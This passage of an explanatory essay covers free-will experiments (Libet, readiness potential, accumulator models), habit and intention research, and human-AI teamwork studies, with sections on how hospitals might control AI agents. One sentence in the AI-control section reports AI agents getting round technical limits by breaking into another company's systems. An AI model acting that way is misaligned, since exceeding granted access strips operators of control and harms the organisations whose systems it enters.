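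Predictions from these early regions were only a little better than guessing, with an accuracy of at most about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In Ashby's terms, choosing between two buttons is a selection of one bit, and a prediction that is right 60 per cent of the time supplies about 0.03 bits of it. A waiter might guess correctly six times in ten whether a regular customer will order tea or coffee, even if the customer hasn't decided before sitting down. The early activity might likewise reflect a slight leaning that the person can still go against.

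The early brain activity might even be a trace of earlier choices. People asked to press buttons at random tend to fall into patterns, and Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) found that a program given only a person's previous presses in a similar task could predict the next one about as well as the brain scans had. Soon and colleagues had tried to rule this out. They selected 14 of 36 people, partly for using both buttons about equally, analysed 12 of them, and showed that the lengths of runs on one button looked random. That makes a large influence from earlier presses unlikely, but a small one might be enough to explain the result, because the effect is itself small.

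John-Dylan Haynes, who led the research, said in idw's 2008 press release that his team did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could still reverse a decision that these areas had prepared.

### How random activity can look like a decision

Libet thought the readiness potential was the brain starting a particular movement. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) instead attributes most of this build-up of brain activity to random fluctuations and to the way researchers average their recordings.

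Accumulator models were already a standard account of how people judge what they see. Someone looking at a distant shape gathers evidence until there is enough to decide that it is a person. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, explain that in daylight the decision comes quickly and depends mostly on the evidence, while in fog it takes longer and depends more on noise in the system. Libet's task is like very thick fog, because participants are told not to base when they move on anything.

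In the model, activity in the brain's movement areas changes at each small step of time by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here x is the current level of activity and Δt is the length of the time step. I is a constant push towards moving, which comes from knowing that the experimenter expects a movement fairly soon. The leak k pulls x back down, more strongly when x is higher. In the noise term, ξ is a new random number at each step, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and c sets the size of the noise. The person moves when x reaches a threshold B.

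Suppose that I = 0.1, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and B = 0.3, with time in seconds. Without noise, x would climb towards I/k = 0.2, where the push and the leak balance. This is below the threshold B, so the person would never move. With noise, x wanders around 0.2 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1, and a chance fluctuation eventually carries it to the threshold.

Now imagine recording a thousand such movements, lining them up at the moment of crossing and averaging backwards, as Libet did. At the crossing, x is 0.3 in every recording. Because x drifts and doesn't jump, it must have been fairly high just before. Further back, the recordings have less and less in common, and their average returns to the usual level. For this kind of process, the average at t seconds before the crossing is roughly

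I/k + (B − I/k)e^(−kt).

| Time before crossing | Average activity |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.24 |
| 1 second | 0.26 |
| 0 seconds | 0.30 |

(The exact averages are somewhat lower, because x can't have crossed the threshold earlier in the same trial.) The average rises slowly for several seconds, although nothing in the equation represents a decision made that far in advance. The researchers averaged only the stretches that ended in a movement, so the average leaves out similar rises that fell back before reaching the threshold.

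Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They chose the push, leak and threshold that best matched how long people waited before moving, and the same values then closely reproduced the early part of the readiness potential. They also tested a new prediction by playing clicks at random times and having participants press as fast as they could after each one. If activity is always drifting up and down, some clicks should arrive when it is already near the threshold, and participants should press faster after those clicks. The fastest third of responses did follow a slow build-up that began before the click, and this could not have been preparation for the click because participants didn't know when it would come.

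On this account, the decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Participants reported the urge at almost the same time, an average of 152 milliseconds before moving, so most of Libet's gap disappears. The model doesn't establish whether the conscious urge helps to cause the movement.

Schurger and colleagues wrote that their study offered a possible explanation of the readiness potential but didn't prove it. Later work has supported part of the idea. Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions* describes simulations by Jake Gavenas, Uri Maoz and Aaron Schurger that examined how slow ramps of this kind arise from spontaneous activity in simple networks of neurons. But *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) reports a pattern that random drift alone doesn't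 explain. Participants waited for a target to appear and could skip ahead, in some blocks when they chose and in others on instruction. Brain activity became more similar from trial to trial before the self-chosen skips. The accumulator model reproduced this only when the researchers assumed that the noise falls before self-initiated actions, which suggests that people do some real preparation.

Against Professional Philosophy's *The Libet Myth* (2026) concludes that Libet's argument fails at every major step, from the reported times to the meaning of the brain signal. That goes too far, because Braun and colleagues confirmed the basic order of events. But the paper is right to reject the claim that the brain had already decided when the signal began to build up, because the same recordings fit a much later decision.

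### Choices with consequences

The moment at which a student flicks a wrist has no consequences. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared inconsequential choices with choices that could affect how much money a charity received. Eighteen people saw pairs of non-profit organisations and pressed a left or right key to pick one. In some trials, the choice could bring the chosen organisation a real donation of $1,000 and the other nothing. In the rest, both would get $500 whichever key the person pressed.

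The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before the consequential ones, even though the finger movements were the same. The accumulator model can explain this, because when people care about the outcome, their reasons push the activity to the threshold and random drift contributes little. People were also slower when the money depended on their choices, and those choices more often matched the preferences they had given beforehand.

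Eoin Travers and Patrick Haggard (2021) found that the difference may not be so sharp. Their participants accepted or rejected gambles, and a signal resembling the readiness potential came before their actions even when the odds gave them good reason to act. The signal was larger when they had no information and had to guess. A missing readiness potential also doesn't show that consciousness started the donation choices, since some other unconscious process could have. But Maoz's experiment does undermine the inference from wrist flicks to decisions in general.

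### Cancelling a prepared movement

Libet himself thought that people still have control, because the last 200 milliseconds or so before an action leave time for a conscious veto. Someone who feels an urge to hit another person can still hold back. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* objects that doing right often means taking action, and a veto can only prevent one.

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) tested how late people can cancel a movement. Ten participants played a game in which they earned points by pressing a button with one foot while a light was green. A computer had learned to recognise each person's readiness potential. When it detected one, it turned the light red, and anyone who pressed the button after that lost points. Participants could still cancel if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to begin. If it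 turned red later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before pressing the button.

The readiness potential therefore doesn't commit a person to moving. One researcher from the group that ran the experiment wrote in a talk abstract for the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium that he had once read such signals as unconscious decisions, and that this finding helped change his mind. The experiment is weaker evidence for Libet's conscious veto, because people stopped in response to an external light. Unconscious preparation could also precede a veto that someone makes without a prompt.

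The result also matters for machines that read brain signals. Engineers could make such a machine faster by having it act as soon as it detects a readiness potential. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that covers the experiment, advises against triggering any critical action this way, because the user would lose the chance to reconsider. A machine that acted on a person's intentions early enough would remove a form of control that people have over ordinary movements.

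### Wegner's illusion and Mele's reply

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that unconscious processes produce both an action and the thought that comes before it. In his view, people feel that the thought caused the action if it came just beforehand, matched the action and there was no other obvious cause.

Some of his evidence comes from an experiment with Thalia Wheatley (1999). A participant and an accomplice of the experimenters moved a computer cursor together over a picture of small objects, while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the accomplice secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop if they heard the object's name a few seconds before it, rather than half a minute before or just after. Wegner also described facilitated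 communication, in which helpers supported the hands of people who couldn't speak and unknowingly typed the messages themselves. People can therefore feel responsible for actions they didn't cause and be unaware of causing others.

The philosopher Alfred Mele accepts these cases, but argues in *Effective Intentions* (2009) that finding some actions without a conscious intention doesn't show that intentions never cause actions. Similarly, optical illusions show that sight can mislead, but people still rely on it to cross the road. Wegner's experiment tests whether the feeling of having caused something is accurate. Even when that feeling is wrong, the intention might still cause the action.

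Mele also distinguishes an urge from a decision. The readiness potential might reflect an urge, or a process that could lead to a decision, and the decision itself might come later. He supports this with reaction times. People who know what movement to make and are waiting for a signal need little more than 200 milliseconds to respond. In Libet's students, the build-up began 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. If they had already formed an intention to move immediately when it began, it's hard to see why they took so much longer.

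A defender of Wegner could reply that consciousness still hasn't been shown to do anything, because the brain state underlying an intention might cause the action by itself. Mele would accept that role for the brain state, since he doesn't think conscious intentions need to act separately from the brain. So they disagree partly about what would count as conscious control. *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (Practical Ethics, 2008) argues that the early brain activity in the scanner study would threaten the idea that "we" choose if "we" meant only the conscious self, but not if it meant the whole person, because the frontopolar cortex is part of the person choosing.

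That answer works for the whole person only if the brain activity expresses what the person wants. Someone who types a request out of settled concern for patients is directing an AI system, even if the concern was unconscious as they typed. If an advertisement had planted the wish a minute earlier, the activity would still have arisen in the person's own brain, but it would be much less clear who was directing the system.

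### Plans made over days or by groups

In experiments on spontaneous button presses, brain activity linked to the movement usually begins before people report a decision. This activity weakly predicts which button they will choose, and they can often still cancel the movement. The experiments suggest that such movements don't usually start with a conscious command.

These experiments also involve longer-term plans, though nobody measured them. Libet's students came back for six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart. They had agreed to take part, understood the instructions and intended to follow them. The accumulator model includes all of this in the constant push I, without which random noise would not produce a movement within a reasonable time. A student may have decided days earlier to attend a session and flick a wrist, while leaving the exact moment of the movement to chance.

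Haynes acknowledged the same limit in remarks quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010), saying that researchers can't reproduce decisions like choosing a house or a job very well in a scanner. People compare houses over weeks, write down figures and ask others what they think. Each step gives them a chance to notice a mistake, whereas the participants in the foot-button game had a fraction of a second to notice one.

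Group decisions are even less like the ones Libet studied. Suppose a hospital board spends three months reading trial results and arguing about whether an AI agent may order tests without a doctor, and then votes. A readiness potential may come before each raised hand, but it can't explain why nine hands went up rather than two. The board can also reverse its decision the following month. Whether the hospital controls the agent depends on whether the agent does what the board decided and stops when the board changes its mind, not on the order of events in any member's brain.

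The experiments don't show that such plans work. None of them followed an intention from the day someone formed it to the day it was due, when habit or a change of mood might have interfered. They also didn't test whether the reasons board members give are the ones that led to their decisions.

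## How far intentions and self-knowledge govern behaviour

Psychologists have used surveys, diaries and experiments to study questions that recordings of finger presses can't answer, such as whether someone who resolves in January to exercise will still be exercising in March. In their research, an intention is a decision or self-instruction to act. Intentions affect what people do over weeks and months, but so do habits and circumstances, and people are often wrong about which of these influenced them.

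### The gap between intention and behaviour

The correlation between intentions and behaviour can overstate how much intentions influence what people do. Across 465 studies, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between what people intended and what they later did. Some of this may reflect past behaviour, since someone who has run every morning for years will both intend to run and go running, whether or not the intention makes any difference. In studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation was 0.22.

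Experiments give a better test, because researchers can change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran combined 47 such experiments. In each, researchers randomly selected who received a treatment, such as a persuasive message about exercise, and the treatment measurably strengthened their intentions.

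On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Suppose that without treatment, half of a group would intend to exercise next week and half would actually exercise. If both measures follow bell curves, the treatment would raise the share who intend to exercise to about 75 per cent and the share who do so to about 64 per cent.

Some of those 14 may have had other reasons. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments in which the treatment did not significantly change intentions, but behaviour still improved by 0.20 standard deviations. A treatment can work in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they can do something. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, which suggests that intentions account for part of the effect.

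The gap between intentions and behaviour is wider for some behaviours than for others. Conner and Norman describe a review of 11 experiments on exercise in which intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.15. They also report that intentions predict behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, who may lack the time, money or opportunity to do what they intend.

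### If-then plans

"I intend to get fit" doesn't specify when to start. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, specifies both an occasion and an action: "If it is Tuesday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the pool." In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations.

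Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan creates a strong mental link between the occasion and the action, so the occasion prompts the person to begin. The swimmer decides on Sunday, and on Tuesday leaving work prompts her to head for the pool. She may be thinking about something else on the way, but she is still doing what she decided to do.

Later, larger tests have been less encouraging. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, recruited 877 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Half chose the days and times of their workouts for the next two weeks, and could have these sent to their calendars. The others recalled when they had exercised over the previous two weeks. Gym entry records show that the planners then visited an average of 2.3 times and the others 2.6 times. The results rule out all but a tiny benefit from planning.

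The gym members took the task seriously, as they were 21 percentage points more likely to go on a day they had planned than on another day. But they planned more visits than they made, and they seem to have picked days when they would probably have gone anyway. Carrera and colleagues asked only for days and times, so a plan with a more vivid trigger, such as passing the gym on the way home, might have worked better.

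Plans may work better for something people do only once. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) asked employees to write down when they would get a flu vaccination, which raised the share who got one by about four percentage points. According to Carrera and colleagues, the benefit appeared at workplaces that offered vaccination on a single day, but not at those that offered it on several. People gain more from remembering the day when they can't go on another one.

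The largest test involved nearly 250,000 students on online courses, some of whom described in advance how they would fit the work into their lives. *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result* (Young, 2020) reports that the researchers expected a clear success because the same exercise had worked well in a smaller study. *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) reports that such exercises made students more active in the first few weeks but did not help more of them finish.

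The estimated benefit of planning also depends on how researchers measure behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an earlier review in which planning improved health behaviour by 0.19 to 0.77 standard deviations when people reported their own behaviour, but by only 0.14 to 0.37 when it was measured objectively. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, a 2026 review by Breitwieser and Reinelt, found that if-then plans helped with many kinds of goal, though the size of the benefit varied widely. Planning probably helps people act on their intentions, but by less than the early figure of 0.65 suggests.

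### How much of daily life is habit

People also do many things without forming a fresh intention. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave American students wristwatches that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking each time. One study followed 70 students for a day and another followed 209 for two days. Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place.

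By this definition, 35 per cent of the activities in the first study were habits, as were 43 per cent in the second, which let students list several activities at once. Washing and dressing were habits 88 per cent of the time, and schoolwork was a habit 32 per cent of the time. In the first study, students were thinking about what they were doing during 40 per cent of their habitual activities and 70 per cent of the others. In the second, the figures were 44 and 60 per cent.

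Habitual activities might simply be easier, so Wood and colleagues looked separately at watching television and driving, which were habits for some students and not for others. They found the same difference. But they defined habits by repetition, not by whether the behaviour was automatic. A student who writes an essay at the same desk every day would count as acting from habit, although writing takes thought.

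In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tried to measure automatic behaviour more directly. They contacted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to ask what they were doing, how automatic it felt and whether they had intended it. The researchers distinguished starting an action out of habit from carrying it out smoothly without much thought. For example, someone might decide to visit a friend, then drive the familiar route there while thinking about dinner.

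Participants said they started 65 per cent of their activities out of habit and carried out 88 per cent habitually. The news report *Life on autopilot* (2025) uses the higher figure for its headline claim that habit drives 90 per cent of daily actions. The 88 per cent figure refers to how people carried out their actions, many of which may have begun with a decision.

People also said that 76 per cent of their activities matched their intentions. According to *Life on autopilot*, 46 per cent of activities were both habitual and intended, and 17 per cent were habitual but not intended, so people meant to do more than 70 per cent of their habitual activities. These figures all come from volunteers' own reports, and someone interrupted while making coffee may say she intended to make it simply because she is making it.

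A habit can serve a goal that someone chose long before. A nurse who decided as a student to protect her patients from infection may now clean her hands at every bedside without thinking. The habit makes her more reliable, because she still cleans her hands when she is tired or worrying about another patient.

But habits can continue after they stop serving any goal. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinemagoers fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they said they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, where the setting did not prompt the habit, they ate less of it.

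### Explaining one's own choices

People often don't notice when they are acting from habit. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) studied whether 809 adults helped with a task online and when 112 students drank coffee. Habit predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood, but people gave more weight to inner states when explaining their own behaviour.

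Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) had argued that such mistakes are common. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. No one mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

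Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually can't observe the processes that lead to their choices, and instead explain those choices with reasons that would sound plausible for anyone. If so, people's explanations are right when the plausible reason happens to be the real one, and a stranger could often guess the reason just as well.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) gave a different explanation of the stockings result. Shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the one before. They would then choose the last pair most often, even though each shopper was comparing quality. A shopper who said "I chose it for the quality" would be accurately describing what they were trying to do, and would leave out only how the layout affected the result.

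Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) also objected that in many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson cited, the researchers found an influence by comparing groups that had seen different things. A participant who saw only one version couldn't make that comparison. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) added that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking about while they work on a problem, but that explanations given afterwards are much less reliable. After these criticisms, Nisbett and Wilson's work still supports the narrower but useful conclusion that people often know what they were trying to do but can miss the factor that decided their choice.

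### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would notice if they got something they hadn't chosen. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed participants a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these trials, he used a card trick to give them the one they hadn't chosen.

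Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. Many explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

A stranger's face doesn't matter much to most people, so Hall and colleagues (2013) ran a similar test on political opinions. Shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, 162 voters answered questions on issues that divided the two main political blocs, such as income tax and health insurance. The researchers secretly changed some answers so that each voter appeared to support the opposite bloc, then asked the voters to explain those answers. Voters corrected only 22 per cent of the changed answers, and 92 per cent of voters accepted the altered overall result as their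 own. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people who had defended a changed answer still leaned towards it a week later.

These results don't show that people have no real preferences. A voter with no firm view on health insurance may have forgotten which box she ticked, and some participants may have been too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. Better questions can also help people notice the swaps. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with photographs and had an interviewer help participants recall in detail how they had made some of their choices. For those choices, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps.

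### The split-brain interpreter

Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients is strong evidence that people invent reasons for their actions. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half can speak.

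In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which suited the snow. When asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, so it apparently made up a reason that fitted what it had seen. Gazzaniga called the process behind this the "interpreter" and argued that everyone's left hemisphere works in a similar way.

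That is a large conclusion to draw from a few patients who had lived with epilepsy for years. P.S. was also unusual in that his right hemisphere understood language well. His left hemisphere had no access to the real reason, whereas the two halves of a healthy brain constantly exchange information. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) questioned how divided such patients are. Their two patients could indicate where a shape had appeared, in speech or with either hand, whichever side they saw it on. Defenders of the older view reply that one hemisphere may pick up hints from the other, for instance through small movements. The shovel case shows that a person can sincerely give a false reason, but not how often people with healthy brains do so.

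### Telling a machine what one wants

People who misreport their reasons may also misstate their goals to a machine. Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI system to give appointments to the patients with the greatest medical need. She believes she has always done this, but she has often moved patients forward because they complained. If the system follows her instruction, it may produce a list that surprises her, but if it learns from her past decisions, it will keep favouring people who complain.

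Her stated principle is probably the better guide here, since she would be embarrassed to see the pattern in her decisions. In other cases, behaviour may reveal something a person forgot to say. A system can't safely assume that either the stated principle or the behaviour is right. The popcorn experiment shows that people can repeatedly do something they don't enjoy, so a machine that treated every habit as a wish would serve some of them badly.

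The system could show the manager both lists and ask which she prefers. But the Swedish experiment suggests that if the system summarised her goals wrongly, she might accept the summary and then defend it. Keeping her original words next to the summary would make a change easier to spot.

### Priming and ego depletion

Two well-known claims once made deliberate control look even weaker, and neither has held up well. The first is social priming, the idea that a slight reminder can change people's behaviour without their noticing. John Bargh and colleagues (1996) had students rearrange sentences containing words linked to old age, such as "bingo". They then walked down a corridor more slowly than students who had seen neutral words.

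Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no difference in walking speed. In a second experiment, people walked more slowly, but only when the experimenters had been told to expect it.

Another famous study reported that people who thought about professors did better at a trivia quiz than people who thought about football hooligans, by about 13 percentage points. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) combined results from 23 laboratories with 4,493 participants and found a difference of 0.14 points. Some simpler kinds of priming remain well established, such as people recognising the word "nurse" faster just after seeing "doctor". But there is now little reason to think that a few stray words can easily change what people do.

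The second claim is ego depletion, the theory that self-control relies on a limited supply that runs down with use. Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998) asked hungry students to eat radishes while freshly baked chocolate biscuits sat in front of them. The students then gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students allowed to eat the chocolate kept trying for about 19.

Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily weakens it, on 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. They used different tasks and found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. Supporters objected to the choice of tasks. Kathleen Vohs, who had published evidence for the theory, then led a study of 3,531 people in 36 laboratories (2021), which found an effect of 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The tasks were short, so the results don't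 show that a doctor decides as well at the end of a night shift as at the start. They do make it unlikely that using self-control for a few minutes substantially weakens it.

Wood and colleagues predicted, partly on the basis of ego depletion, that activities outside a person's habits would be more stressful than habitual ones. The students did rate them as more stressful, but only slightly, at 1.59 against 1.51 on a five-point scale.

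### Control through rules and surroundings

People who succeed at long-term goals may do so partly by avoiding temptation. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017) contacted 159 students several times a day for a week, then checked their progress towards their goals at the end of term. Students who met more temptations made less progress, while those who put more effort into resisting did no better than the rest. The study can't prove that avoiding temptation caused the progress, but that explanation fits what people do in daily life. Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010) explain in *Can't control yourself* that people usually handle temptation by removing the tempting thing or turning their attention elsewhere.

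Strong habits are an exception. In Quinn and colleagues' diary studies, people controlled unwanted habits best by watching for slips and telling themselves "don't do it." This takes attention, so it is hard to keep up. A change of surroundings can help for longer. Wood and colleagues (2005) followed students who moved to a new university and found that habits such as exercising and watching television tended to survive only if the new setting resembled the old one. Where it didn't, students' intentions had more influence on what they did.

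People can also bind themselves in advance. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Smokers who signed up deposited money for six months and lost it all if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11 per cent signed up. Even so, smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference remained after a year.

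All of these methods require an intention. Somebody has to want to stop smoking before opening the account, or want to swim before making a plan for Tuesday. But much of the intention's effect comes through these early steps, which change what happens later when the person is busy, tired or tempted.

### Rules for controlling AI

Institutions can apply the same method to machines. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order tests and treatments, and asks the doctor on duty to cancel any order that looks wrong. Its control over the agent then depends on what one doctor, who may be tired, notices. The hospital could instead decide beforehand that the agent may order blood tests but not surgery. If it gives the agent no access to the surgical booking system, the agent cannot book surgery even when the doctor isn't watching.

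A hospital board can also compensate for its members' limited knowledge of their own reasons. It can write down its goals before it sees the agent's results, and ask people who disagree to comment. A year later, it can compare what the agent did with the original document instead of relying on what members remember wanting. Groups can still deceive themselves, and the minutes may record a respectable reason for a decision the board made to save money, but outsiders can at least check the original document.

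Surgical checklists suggest that rules work only if people follow them. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues (2009) had staff at eight hospitals around the world use a checklist to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. When the Canadian province of Ontario encouraged its hospitals to adopt checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths barely changed, going from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent. One possible reason is that some staff ticked the boxes without making the checks. A rule that a doctor must approve each of an AI agent's orders could fail in the same way if doctors began approving them out of habit.

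Technical limits, such as withholding a password, don't depend on anyone's attention. However, they cover only dangers that somebody foresaw, and an agent might find a way round them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An institution therefore also needs people who look for unexpected behaviour, can stop the agent at once, and have the authority to change the rules afterwards.

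If the company that sells the agent decides which actions need approval and which option appears first on the screen, it will influence what the hospital's staff do. A hospital that wants to direct the agent needs to be able to change those settings itself.

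## Whether people think better with AI and keep the ability without it

A hospital that keeps its AI agent under control still needs to know whether its doctors do better work because of it. Researchers look at what people produce with AI, whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone, and what the person can do once the AI is gone. These measures can give different results. For example, a driver with a navigation app may find an unfamiliar address sooner than before, do no better than a driverless taxi with the same map, and get lost without the app.

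### A formula for joint capability

Di Santi and Florida, whose amplification index compares a pair with its better member, also propose a formula for what the two can do together. Q is performance on a particular task, such as the share of cases a doctor diagnoses correctly. Q_H is the person's score alone, Q_A is the AI's, and Q_HA is their joint score:

Q_HA = Q_H + Q_A + αQ_H Q_A.

The number α stands for how productively the two interact. Di Santi and Florida call the formula an idealised model, and it can't hold literally for a score that stops at 100 per cent. A doctor who gets 60 per cent right and an AI that gets 70 per cent right would already add up to 130 per cent. In a computer simulation they use a more plausible version for tasks done with AI:

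Q_HA = Q_A + αQ_H Q_A.

Here the AI's own score is the starting point, and human skill adds to it only if α is above zero. If α were 0.25 for the doctor and the AI just described, their joint score would be 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.805. If α were zero, it would be 0.70 however good the doctor was.

Di Santi and Florida's regular tests without AI give a drift rate, which is the change in the person's score divided by the time between tests. Suppose the doctor's unaided score drops by ten points in a year. (All the numbers are invented.)

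| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 60% | 50% |
| AI alone | 70% | 70% |
| Together | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Amplification index | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The joint score has fallen by less than two points, which a hospital would probably attribute to chance, so it would need the test without AI to detect the loss.

The simulation gave 1,000 artificial workers, each with six skills, a stream of random tasks. Depending on the condition, they used AI for all, half or none of the tasks. Doing a task alone built skill almost 50 times as fast as doing it with AI, and repeated use of AI could make existing skill decay.

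Workers who always used AI ended with very little skill, and their results exactly matched the AI's. Those who never used it kept their skill but performed much worse than the AI. Workers who used it half the time came close to the AI's results but did not beat them. Removing skill decay only raised their index from −0.028 to −0.021, and none of another 2,640 combinations of settings produced a positive index. When Di Santi and Florida added the interaction term, the index was positive in 556 of 1,215 runs, but never when the AI was 90 per cent reliable.

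These results follow largely from the rules Di Santi and Florida wrote. In the original version, a task done with AI received roughly the AI's own score, so human skill could not raise it. In the later version, if the AI is better than the human, the index for an assisted task equals αQ_H, so the choice of α largely determines the result. The speeds of learning and forgetting are also assumptions. The researchers acknowledge this and present the simulation as a test of whether their measures can distinguish patterns of use.

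One of the measures, drift, did poorly on that test. Workers who always used AI had lost most of their skill by the end, but their average drift was −0.0004, far smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the loss had presumably happened earlier, when they had more skill to lose. An employer who starts testing staff after years of heavy AI use could get the same reassuring result, which is a reason to test them before they start using AI.

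### When a pair beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

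One set of experiments shows how both results can arise. The tasks differed, but the screen layout and the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's mistakes were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would be right about 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds, so combining their judgements could have improved accuracy on both tasks. People achieved most of that gain with the birds, but they overruled the AI in the wrong cases when judging hotel reviews, and the AI would have done better alone.

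Across the 106 experiments, too, the pair beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If that is right, amplification in the strict sense gets harder as AI improves, because people will more often be the weaker partner.

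In more than 95 per cent of these systems, though, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Pairs also looked more promising on creative tasks such as writing than on choosing from a list. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks, but there were so few results that the true figure could be zero.

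The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Their October update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53, but the pairs fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. This suggests that generative AI hasn't eliminated the shortfall. The shortfall is bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the increase isn't evidence that pairs have got worse.

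Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so there is no way to tell from the rest whether people using AI did better than the AI would have by itself. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers warn that the agents may have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly.

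*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a well-known medical example of the shortfall, a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers had written careful instructions for the model, but the doctors got no training in using it, so the trial partly measured how well people can use an unfamiliar tool.

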